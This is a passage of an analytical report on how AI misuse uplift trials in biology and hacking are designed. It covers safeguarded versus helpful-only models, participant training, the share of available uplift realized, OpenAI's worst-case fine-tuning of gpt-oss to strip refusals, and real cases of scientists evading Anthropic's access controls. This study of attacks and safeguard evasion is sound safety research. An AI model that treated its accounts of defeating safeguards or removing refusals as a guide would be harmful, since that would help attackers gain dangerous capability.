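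Checking answers is the hardest part to teach, and a warning is probably not enough. It would make sense for participants to practice on problems where the model gives a convincing wrong answer, commit to an answer of their own, and then see the mistake and how they could have caught it. They would also need some problems that the model gets right, or they might just learn to distrust it. This is a reasonable guess, since no trial described here tested this kind of practice.

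Training both groups to use the model before randomization keeps the comparison fair, but participants then learn about the model before they have met the problems they will need it for. This hardly matters in a one-day trial. In an eight-week trial, a second session after a week or two could address difficulties participants have had, such as leaving out details or giving up on the model after one bad answer. Only the AI group would have a use for that session, so the researchers would have to keep any biology out of it or teach the same biology to the controls.

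It is uncertain how much of this carries over to misuse trials. Most of these experiments used models that are now old, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poor prompts much better, so a course in prompting may help less than it did in 2023. Skill in checking answers may have become more important, if the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Participants in these trials were also unlikely to run into refusals, while someone using a safeguarded model for a harmful project would run into them often.

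Feedback also comes more slowly in the lab. The consultants had the interview notes and could have checked GPT-4's answer against them within minutes. A novice growing cells may wait days to find out that something has gone wrong, and even then won't know whether the model's advice or their own technique was to blame. People learn slowly under those conditions, and half an hour of training at a desk may not help them much.

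## Ways to separate the model's contribution from the user's

Unlike Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study of consultants, none of the misuse trials covered here randomly assigned training in AI use. Comparing the trials with one another doesn't make up for this.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest misuse trials, which RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people attempted three simulated cyberattacks, and half of the participants used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the differences in completed attacks between the groups with and without AI were not statistically significant. Half of the AI group met refusals, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages.

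The table sets that trial beside the earlier ones. A dash marks a detail that the trial's published account or summary doesn't give.

| Trial | Participants | Safeguards | Tools for the model | Training in AI use | Time | Model-alone score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, planning (2024) | 12 teams of three | In place | Chat window | Two-page introduction | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours each | – |
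| OpenAI, experts (2024) | 50 | Refusals largely removed | None | Course with practice | Up to 5 hours | – |
| OpenAI, students (2024) | 50 | In place | None | Course with practice | Up to 5 hours | – |
| Meta, planning (2024) | Pairs | – | Search, stored papers, code | – | 6 hours | – |
| Meta, hacking (2024) | 62 | "Unmoderated" model | Chat window | – | 1 hour with the model | On a different target |
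| Anthropic, planning (2025) | 8 to 10 per group | Removed | Research tools, any other software | None | Up to two days | – |
| Los Alamos (2025) | 10 | – | Text chat, deep research | Help from staff | Three days per attempt | – |
| Active Site (2025) | 153 | Classifiers off | Several models, image upload | Four hours | 156 hours over eight weeks | – |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, short questions (2026) | 10 | In place | Several models, Deep Research | – | 1.5 to 6 hours each | Yes |
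| Scale AI and SecureBio, long tasks (2026) | 47 | In place | Several models, Deep Research | – | 5 to 13 hours | Yes, on the virology task |
| Anthropic, virology protocol (2026) | 18 | Helpful-only model | Chat with web search | – | 16 hours over three days | Five agent runs, with more tools |
| RAND and AISI, hacking (2026) | 157 | In place | – | – | – | – |

Almost any two rows differ in several parts of the configuration. For example, Scale AI and SecureBio's novices gained a lot from mid-2025 models, while Active Site's gained little from much the same models. But Active Site's participants took a course, worked for far longer, did their tasks at a laboratory bench and were unlikely to meet refusals. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered uplift.

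A statistical analysis of all the rows together wouldn't solve the problem. There are only 12 rows, they differ in model and task as well as in everything the table lists, and some features tend to occur together. For instance, OpenAI's experts and Anthropic's virology participants had both unusually permissive models and doctoral-level training in biology. Anthropic came closest to changing only one thing when it moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on the same virology task with the same number of days, but the biologists were different people.

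### Crossing safeguards with training

The most direct way to separate the model's contribution from the user's is a factorial design, which varies both within one trial. Researchers would randomly assign each member of the AI group to a safeguarded or a helpful-only version of the same model, and separately assign each one to take a course in using it or not. This produces four AI groups that differ only in model version and training.

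Suppose that 10% of controls succeed, and that the AI groups have these invented success rates:

| | Safeguarded model | Helpful-only model | Gain from removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| Training | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Gain from training | 5 points | 20 points | |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect across the levels of the other factor. The main effect of removing safeguards is (10 + 25) ÷ 2 = 17.5 percentage points, and that of training is (5 + 20) ÷ 2 = 12.5 points. The interaction is the amount by which one factor changes the effect of the other, which here is 25 − 10 = 15 points. The training row gives the same result (20 − 5).

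In this example, training adds little while the model keeps refusing and much more once it stops. The uplift would be 5 points in a trial of untrained people with the public model, and 35 points in a trial of trained people with the helpful-only model. Adding the separate effects of training the untrained users (5 points) and removing their safeguards (10 points) to the first trial's result would give an expected uplift of only 20 points.

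Training could instead matter more with safeguards on, because the courses at RAND and OpenAI included advice on dealing with refusals, and that may have been the most useful part. No misuse trial has tested which pattern is right, so the effect of training measured with a safeguarded model may not hold for a helpful-only one.

A course might also improve people's work without AI, so researchers would need to train half of the control group too. If training raised the controls from 10% to 14%, 4 of the 20 points that training added with the helpful-only model would probably not come from skill at using AI.

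The main drawback of a factorial trial is the number of participants it needs. By the usual standard, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. With the success rates above, that takes about 185 people across the four AI groups for the main effect of safeguards, 360 for training and 1,000 for the interaction. The design uses participants quite efficiently for main effects, because each person contributes to both comparisons, but a reader worried about a skilled attacker usually wants to know the interaction. A trial large enough to measure it would give about 500 people access to a helpful-only model.

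Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the small trial at Los Alamos, concluded that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests. They argue that people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, that outcomes are too hard to measure, and that nobody currently uses these studies for a simple yes-or-no decision. They would rather record in detail what people do and where they go wrong. They have a point about laboratory work, since nobody is likely to put 1,000 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. But a randomized comparison is still meaningful when people vary, though it needs more participants, and Anthropic did use the result of a planning trial in deciding to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. A factorial trial of a shorter task on a computer seems feasible.

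But it is hard to choose a suitable task. Safeguards have little to block in harmless tasks like Active Site's, so the two versions of the model will produce similar results. A task sensitive enough to trigger refusals requires vetted participants and close supervision. In 2024, OpenAI had both versions of GPT-4 and could have randomly divided its experts between them, but under its security rules it could not give the students the research version.

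A helpful-only model may also be slightly weaker than the public one, as Anthropic suspected of the version its testers used. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than versions without them. If the helpful-only model is weaker, the trial would understate what the safeguards prevent. Researchers could estimate the difference in ability by giving both versions a test that neither has reason to refuse.

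### Comparing people with the model alone

A model-alone score needs no participants, and a developer can produce one for every new model. To be comparable with the participants' scores, it should come from the same questions, with the same materials, answer format and marking. When a task is too long for a single answer, the developer can run the model as an agent instead.

It would help to score the model twice without participants. For the first score, researchers would paste in the task exactly as participants received it, which shows what someone with almost no AI proficiency could get by copying the answer. For the second, specialists in elicitation would choose the prompts and tools. If participants scored below the first, they probably missed correct answers they could easily have had. If they scored between the two, better prompting might have helped them.

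The results can then go into a simple measure, the share of available uplift realized:

share = (AI group − control group) ÷ (model alone − control group)

A share of 0 means the AI group did no better than the controls, and a share of 1 means it matched the model. In the invented example near the start, where participants obtained a model's answer on some share *d* of attempts, this measure equals *d*. The model-alone score stands in for the result of a highly proficient user, which is hard to measure directly.

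The scores in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* can be used to estimate this share for some sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues don't calculate it, so the estimates in the last column below are this report's own, based on their published figures.

| Questions | Controls | AI group | Model alone | Share realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | 1.01 |
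| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.492 (best model) | At most 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 0.422 | 0.605 (best model) | At most 0.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | At least 1.32 |

The study's text gives all three scores only for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where the share is (0.413 − 0.104) ÷ (0.411 − 0.104) = 0.309 ÷ 0.307, or about 1.0. For the other three sets, the table shows what the share would be if the controls had scored zero. On molecular biology and LAB-Bench, a higher control score would make the share smaller. For example, a control score of 0.10 on molecular biology would give a share of 0.39. On Humanity's Last Exam, a control score above zero but below the best model's would make the share larger.

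The share of 1.0 is imprecise because the AI group gave only perhaps 80 answers to the pathogen questions. If those answers were all independent, the share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 1.35, and the true range is probably wider because the answers came from ten people. The share is also calculated from the average model's score. If the best model had scored 0.55 (an invented figure), the participants would have realized about 69% of what it offered.

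The same calculation works for the medical trials. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74% and GPT-4 alone 92%, so the share was 2 ÷ 18, or 11%. In the other trial, clinicians who saw a customised GPT's opinion first scored 85%, those with ordinary resources 75% and the AI alone 90%, so the share was 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. The trials used different people and cases, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that a better interface can help users get much of the benefit they otherwise miss.

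### When the share misleads

The formula assumes that the people and the model took the same test. Scale AI and SecureBio prompted the models to select every correct statement but left participants to ask for that themselves, so some of the missing share on molecular biology may come from the difference in instructions. The people also had more time and could search the web, which could raise the share.

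Long-form virology is a worse case, because the marking differed and the researchers scored refusals as zero. Participants also received the key paper, whereas the models had to find the right literature themselves, and consistently did.

The formula gives a meaningless result on this task. Controls scored 0.582, the AI group scored 0.534, and the average model scored lower still. If the model's average were 0.40, the share would be (0.534 − 0.582) ÷ (0.40 − 0.582) = −0.048 ÷ −0.182, or 26%. That would suggest participants captured about a quarter of the available uplift, but by these scores there was none to capture. The share is meaningful only when the model alone does clearly better than the controls.

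Participants' own knowledge also affects the share. A biologist who corrects a model's mistakes may outscore the model, which puts the share above 1, but someone with the same knowledge and more AI proficiency might have done better still. A participant who knows a lot but uses the model badly can have a share close to 1, because their knowledge can make up for the poor use. On Humanity's Last Exam, a share of at least 1.32 might reflect good use of the models, but some participants had also found questions from that test posted online.

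Researchers can't calculate this share for bench work, because there is no model-alone score to use as the denominator. They could still calculate it for a step that needs no laboratory skill, such as choosing the pieces of DNA in Active Site's trial.

### Expert prompters and operators

Researchers could instead recruit a group of expert prompters and measure what they achieve. These participants would have long experience of getting good work out of models but would know no more biology than the other novices, and they would use the same model for the same number of hours.

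Expert prompters would need their own control group, because they are probably also better than average at searching the web, reading technical papers and sticking with a hard problem. Suppose that ordinary novices succeed 10% of the time without a model and 25% with one, while expert prompters succeed 18% of the time without it and 45% with it. The experts' uplift is 27 points and the novices' is 15, so expertise seems to have added 12 points to uplift. Comparing only the groups with AI would give a difference of 20 points, which includes the 8-point gap that exists without the model. Even the 12 points might partly reflect something else about the experts, because prompting skill was not randomly assigned.

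RAND's 2024 exercise shows why the extra controls matter. The members of its top-scoring team were experienced with language models, and an expert group without a model would have helped test whether the team succeeded because of careful reading.

Trials that sort participants by subject expertise can't measure their AI proficiency, since a novice hacker, for example, may be good or bad at using a chatbot. Aguirre and colleagues divided their participants by technical skill. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The novices' gain was largest on the opening questions, which the researchers call "onboarding" uplift. The model seemed to help people get started, through basic skills, motivation or both. This suggests that a model can replace some technical skill, although the evidence is weak.

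They also found that novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not significant either. Because each comparison includes only people who finished, it would understate the time saved if AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have failed.

A more radical option is to have a trained operator use the model on each participant's behalf. Participants would tell the operator what they wanted to know, and the operator would write the prompts, question the answers and pass on the result. AI proficiency would then be roughly the same across the AI group. If novices were randomly assigned either to use the model themselves or to go through an operator, the difference in their results would show how much uplift was lost through poor use of the model.

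The operator who runs the model for a participant must not supply any biology, so researchers would want operators who know models well but know almost nothing about the subject. Each control participant would need an assistant to search the web for them, because otherwise the trial would also measure the value of having a second person. Anthropic's crop-protection exercise and the Los Alamos pilot both gave people some help with using the model, but neither had a comparison group that used the model without that help.

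Operators are expensive. Hong and colleagues had 77 people in the AI group and 76 controls, each with 156 hours in the laboratory. Giving every participant in both groups an operator would take nearly 24,000 hours of work, or about $1.2 million at the $50 an hour that Scale AI and SecureBio paid their technical participants. Sharing an operator among several people would cost less, but one excellent or careless operator could then affect the results of all of them. An operator may also miss what the participant can see at the bench, and novices who don't know what to ask the model will sometimes have the same trouble with an operator.

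### Practice and a test before randomization

A cheaper approach is to give all participants a few weeks of practice with the model, test them, and then assign them to groups. The test would use problems unrelated to the trial's task, including some on which the model gives a convincing wrong answer. This would measure AI proficiency more directly than asking people how often they use chatbots, as Active Site did.

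Researchers could then randomize within bands of similar scores and estimate uplift for the most proficient people by comparing them with equally proficient controls. But the groups would again be small. With 150 participants, the top third would be 50 people, 25 in each group, and a rise in success from 10% to 25% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Researchers could instead admit only people who pass, but if one applicant in three did, they would have to train and test 450 people to fill a trial of 150.

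The test scores wouldn't prove that proficiency caused a larger gain, because people who do well with a model may also be more careful in general. Randomly assigning participants to a long or short practice period would avoid this problem. But controls who have just spent weeks learning what a model can do may be more tempted to cheat by using one.

Many chatbots now remember their users, so part of what looks like a participant's improving skill could be the chatbot adapting to them. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a paper on why people respond differently to chatbots, points out that such a system can't count as a fixed treatment, since its behaviour changes as it accumulates conversations with one person. After hundreds of exchanges, two participants in the same AI group may be using chatbots that behave quite differently. Researchers can turn the memory off or start everyone on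 a new account when the trial begins, though real users would keep the benefit of memory.

### What practitioners say about proficiency

In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, the March version of their interview study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners address differences in participants' AI proficiency in four ways. They measure proficiency and filter people during recruitment, randomize within levels of prior experience, give introductory training, or adjust for skill in the analysis.

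Randomizing within skill levels guards against a chance imbalance in skill between the groups, but doesn't make anyone more skilled. Training raises the whole group's skill by an unknown amount. Filtering for proficient users gives an estimate that is useful if they are the people of concern, though it is little guide to the average person's results. Adjusting for skill afterwards is the cheapest remedy, but the least convincing way to learn how skill affects the results, because skill was never randomized. The practitioners regarded analysis after the fact as a complement to good design, although several noted that the detailed conversation logs from these trials make it more informative than usual.

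One practitioner observed that even repeating a trial with the same people six months later would not reliably show how the technology had changed, because they would be more familiar with language models by then. Another pointed out that a researcher can rerun a benchmark when a reviewer asks about a different model, but a trial needs a new group of participants, who bring their own level of skill. A practitioner from an AI company suggested using AI agents in place of people in pilot studies, to find badly designed tasks before paying human participants. Paskov and colleagues accept this as an aid to design but warn that agents may not behave as people do.

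In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 16 of the 53 people they contacted, and only one of the 16 worked at an AI company. The four remedies therefore record what a fairly small, mostly academic group was doing or recommending at that time. Nobody had compared the remedies to find out which works best.

Part of the difficulty is that "uplift" has several meanings, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids it as a main label. Safety researchers tend to use it for a gain in ability that creates or increases a risk, while people who study work use it for any measurable improvement in performance. A trial of typical employees can measure that improvement well without showing what the most skilled of them could do. Scale AI concludes from its own trial that risk depends on both the model's capability and how well people can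 work with it.

### What STREAM asks evaluators to disclose

Better reporting would at least show readers which parts of a configuration changed. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society when designing STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria in six categories. A developer's report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

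To separate the model's contribution from the user's, evaluators should identify the exact version of the model, say whether it is the one the developer released, and estimate the difference in ability if it isn't. They should say which safeguards were active, describe how they elicited the model's performance, and report results under alternative testing conditions. They should also give the number of runs and some measure of uncertainty. When they compare a model with people, they should describe who the people were, how they were recruited and encouraged to do their best, and how their test differed from the model's. Readers need these details before calculating a share of available uplift.

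However, the first version of STREAM covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and McCaslin and colleagues say that meeting it isn't enough for an uplift study. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies, including on participants' skill with AI and whether to train them, but it has no scored criteria. A developer could therefore meet the whole standard without reporting enough about its human trials to fill in the training and time columns of the table above.

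Secrecy doesn't fully excuse those gaps. STREAM lets a developer withhold dangerous details if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, receives them and confirms this in the published report. Publishing the length of a prompting course or the number of hours participants had would rarely be dangerous anyway. The standard assesses only how fully a developer reports its tests, so a badly designed trial can score well. If developers also released anonymous results for each participant, with a proficiency score and the model-alone result on the same task, outside researchers could check how much of the uplift depended on the user.

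## From study participants to skilled malicious users

Decisions about safeguards usually depend on how much uplift a capable attacker could get, which may be far more than a trial's participants got. For example, the novices in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial could have scored much higher on some tests by copying the best model's answers. Differences in conditions could move the estimate in either direction, because an attacker may have more time than the participants but a worse laboratory. In his post for METR, Righetti says it isn't yet known whether trials overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps with biology in the real world.

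### Why trials may understate the danger

Those who think trials understate the danger point out that participants are volunteers who work to a timetable for a few hours or weeks, while an attacker could practise with a model for months. Attackers may also be more skilled and determined than the volunteers. They can consult several companies' models, wait for better tools, or alter a model they have downloaded.

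Hong and colleagues accept that much of this applies to Active Site's laboratory trial. They note that newer AI built for biology makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences, a task that the models their participants used often got wrong. They also expect novices to become better at getting help from models as the technology becomes more familiar.

The effect of months of practice is unknown. METR's programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with an AI code editor, but a patient attacker could practice for much longer. The two large biology trials of 2025 gave participants several models, so their results include some of the benefit of combining models.

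More able attackers might not gain more from a model than less able ones. In Active Site's control group, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells (P = 0.020). The pattern was similar in the AI group, and the researchers found no sign that the effect of model access depended on reasoning ability (P = 0.90). Unusually able attackers would probably succeed more often than the volunteers, but they might do so without AI too. The trial was too small to rule out that uplift varies with reasoning ability.

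### OpenAI's worst-case study of an open-weight model

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI was preparing to release. They argued that tests of the released version alone would miss what a determined attacker could do by training it further.

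OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this role themselves. They produced a version of OpenAI's open-weight model that almost never refused, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The study had no human participants, so it compared the model's test scores with those of other open-weight models and of OpenAI's o3. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only o3 as a stand-in for what an attacker could get from a closed model by defeating its safeguards.

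On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, and the modified version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. The modified version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, although the team had built training data to address that weakness. It outscored o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, the modified version and o3 were about equal on average.

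The extra training made little difference to hacking performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing rarely helped. Without hints, every model, including o3, failed on all the simulated networks. In biology, however, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool, so the large budget may have mattered less than it seems.

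OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the modified model had not reached "High" capability. In biology, that is the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI cited these findings in deciding to release gpt-oss.

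The study may still have underestimated what an attacker could do because, as the researchers acknowledge, its training data were limited and its tools fairly simple. They also didn't modify the rival open-weight models in the same way, so those models' scores may understate how dangerous they are. If so, gpt-oss adds less to the risk than it appears to, but the existing risk is larger. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

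Active Site's trial provides some of the missing evidence about human users. Its novices could use o3 and other models on harmless tasks, but they completed the core tasks no more often than the controls. A modified gpt-oss of similar ability would probably not have helped those novices much more. This is less reassuring about skilled users, and it doesn't apply to the much stronger open-weight models released since August 2025.

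### Why trials may overstate the danger

Conversely, researchers may provide things an attacker would have to obtain alone. Anthropic gave biologists unfiltered models. Active Site gave novices a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials that included the ones they needed, and the novices didn't have to worry about being caught. Hong and colleagues left acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory out of their study. They also divided the project into separate tasks and simplified some of them. They caution against concluding that their participants could have set up a laboratory or carried out a whole project.

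Suppose, for example, that a model raises someone's chance of completing the laboratory work from 10% to 20%, and that their chance of managing everything else is 5%. Their overall chance of success rises from 0.5% to 1%, so an uplift of 10 percentage points in the trial becomes half a percentage point for the whole attack. But their overall chance has still doubled, and a model might also help with the other stages. If it made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three stages, the overall chance would be about 2.7 times as high.

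The risk of detection also limits an attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. A well-funded attacker might make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention. A trial that allows unlimited attempts leaves out this risk.

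How generous a trial is depends on the attacker being considered. Scientists in a state laboratory may already have everything that Active Site supplied. Active Site also barred both groups from sending email or asking questions on forums, which a real novice could do. Because the restriction applied to both groups, it may have lowered their success rates without reducing uplift.

### The best participants and the average

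An attack has to work only once, so an average score can be misleading. Suppose a plan needs 90 points out of 100 to be workable. A model that raises everyone from 30 to 50 produces a large average uplift but no workable plan. A model that helps only the strongest participant, from 85 to 95, barely changes the average but produces one. This is a good reason to look at the best participants, who may also resemble a skilled attacker more closely than the typical volunteer.

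The top score among ten people is an unstable estimate. If researchers draw ten people at random, the most capable will be between the 69th and the 99.7th percentile of the population 95% of the time, which ranges from about the top third to the top 1 in 400. If scores follow a bell curve, the top score also varies from trial to trial almost twice as much as the average of the ten does.

The top score also tends to rise with group size. Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview had 12 biologists with the model and six without. Even if the model had made no difference, the best of the 12 would on average have beaten the best of the six by about 0.36 standard deviations.

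In that trial, the best protocol had no fewer critical failures than the best one written with Claude Opus 4.6, although the average had improved. Perhaps the newer model helped weaker users more than strong ones, but one protocol from each group is very little evidence. Active Site's trial was much larger, but so few participants finished the core tasks that we can't learn much from it either about what the best users gained.

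Researchers could ask the top performers to do a second, different task, which would show how much of their success was luck. Recruiting people for their skill, with equally skilled controls, would be better, because the average of a skilled group is more stable than one person's score. Even a large ordinary trial will usually include no one with very rare talent. A random group of 77 people has about a 7% chance of including anyone with one-in-a-thousand skill.

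### Real users in Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some evidence about real users. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. All five involved working scientists, and several were linked to state programmes. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and their work could have served medicine or defence as well as weapons.

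One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu viruses and how they adapt to mammals. Judging from the data, the research group probably had the virus itself. Safety classifiers confined the researcher to some of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help these models gave was mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a user's entire grant application for work on a different family of viruses. The classifiers allowed this because the proposal focused on weakening a virus.

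The classifiers also let through most of the work in two cases involving toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, but these users were trained researchers studying new compounds. In the remaining case, a service for dozens of life scientists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. A trial of one company's safeguarded model would miss that option.

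These users already had much of what Active Site's novices lacked, including scientific training and, in at least some cases, suitable laboratories. They mostly sought help with planning, analysis and writing. The novices' difficulty with lab work is therefore a poor guide to what a model could do for these users.

Outside biology, a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons used Claude in place of software engineers. It assigned one copy of Claude to write code, another to review it and a third to do research. Researchers have not reported such organised use of AI by participants in the biology trials. The group already knew its hardware and had test-fired a rocket, although the test appears to have failed.

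In hacking, by contrast, AI seems to have replaced expertise that attackers once needed. Anthropic found individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

The cases are a poor sample of malicious users. Anthropic chose the most notable ones and could include only people it had caught. It regards openly stated malicious intent as a sign of an unsophisticated user, because skilled users know how to make their work look legitimate. The most skilled users may therefore be missing, along with anyone who runs an open-weight model privately. The cases also had no controls, so any uplift is the investigators' estimate.

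Anthropic takes the biological cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its access controls, not as evidence of imminent threats made possible by Claude. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, went further in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, calling the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. The published details don't establish that the scientists were developing weapons.

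### Will experts reach dangerous capability first?

Some people working on biosecurity argue that trials of novices measure the wrong thing. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should be able to use a model's new abilities before novices can. By the time novices succeed, models may have been helping experts overcome their particular obstacles for years. These critics add that not all past attackers were novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher.

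One reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt a mass-casualty attack, whatever their training. A country of 300 million people would have about 300 such people, while its 200,000 biology PhDs would include 0.2 on average. For the two groups to pose equal risk, an expert would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is possible if a novice's chance is close to zero. The calculation also depends on intent being equally common in both groups, and it leaves out state programmes, which recruit experts deliberately.

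*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states.

The argument about experts can hold even if they gain less than novices. If a dangerous project requires a score of 80, an expert who starts at 70 needs only 10 points of uplift, while a novice who starts at 20 needs 60. A trial could find more uplift among novices even though experts crossed the threshold first. This seems to be the most persuasive version of the argument, but it depends on experts lacking something a model can supply. An expert who lacks only a laboratory may gain very little from a chatbot.

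Trials have not settled this question. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, but the experts had a different version of GPT-4. None of the trials described here compared experts with and without a model in a laboratory. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now, but acknowledges that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new.

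Developers' assurances about skilled users have also become weaker. Anthropic says its 2025 models clearly couldn't give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can't say the same of its current models. OpenAI's definition of High capability in 2025 used novices as its example. A model could fall below such a threshold and still help an expert finish something dangerous.

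### Which configuration answers which question

No single configuration can answer every question about misuse.

| Question | What the AI group needs |
|---|---|
| How much does the public product help a typical novice? | Safeguarded model and ordinary participants |
| How much does the public product help a skilled attacker? | Safeguarded model and participants as skilled and persistent as that attacker |
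| How much harm could follow if the safeguards failed? | Helpful-only model and highly proficient participants |
| What could an attacker do with downloaded weights? | A model modified with the attacker's skills and budget |

A helpful-only model gives an estimate of what the safeguards are holding back. It does not give the risk as deployed, which also depends on how often attackers defeat the safeguards. If *p* is that probability, then

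expected uplift = *p* × (uplift without safeguards) + (1 − *p*) × (uplift with safeguards working)

Suppose the uplift is 30 percentage points without safeguards and 5 points when the safeguards work. If attackers defeat the safeguards 20% of the time, the expected uplift is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points. Skilled attackers would probably defeat them more often than ordinary participants, so a trial that gives unpractised users a safeguarded model could underestimate the risk from the deployed model. A trial with a helpful-only model would overestimate that risk if the safeguards usually work.

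An attacker who never defeats a model's safeguards may still be able to get its abilities elsewhere. Anthropic warns that when another company trains a model on Claude's answers without permission, Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic also found that such copying could pass on dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contained little biology.

When to run a trial also depends on the kind of release. Righetti suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year, separately from product launches, because a developer can strengthen a closed model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. He makes an exception for releases that a developer can't reverse. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the worst-case test of an open-weight model has to come before its release.

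### The EU's standard for elicitation

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI covers both a model's abilities and its safeguards. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise the risk of under-elicitation. At the least, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the scenario. They must also match the tools and other conditions in which they expect people to use the model.

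Under other appendices, evaluators should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, and signatories must test whether their safeguards withstand deliberate attack. A developer that followed all of this would have evidence about both parts of the calculation above.

The standard leaves room for interpretation because the relevant attacker depends on the scenario. Participants might need only a short course in prompting to match a lone novice, but matching a state laboratory could require specialists, custom software and months of work. Active Site's four-hour course might therefore be enough for some scenarios and far too little for others. These appendices do not explain how to measure an attacker's skill at elicitation or how much training participants in an uplift trial should have.

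The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with this requirement. It mentions measures such as giving a model more computing power, better tools or further training. These can bring out more of a model's ability in automated tests, but they don't by themselves make a trial's participants better at questioning the model or catching its mistakes.

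Signing the code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the incentive to sign as being that signatories who follow the code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. But the code itself, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces on an unofficial website in *Code of Practice*, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.
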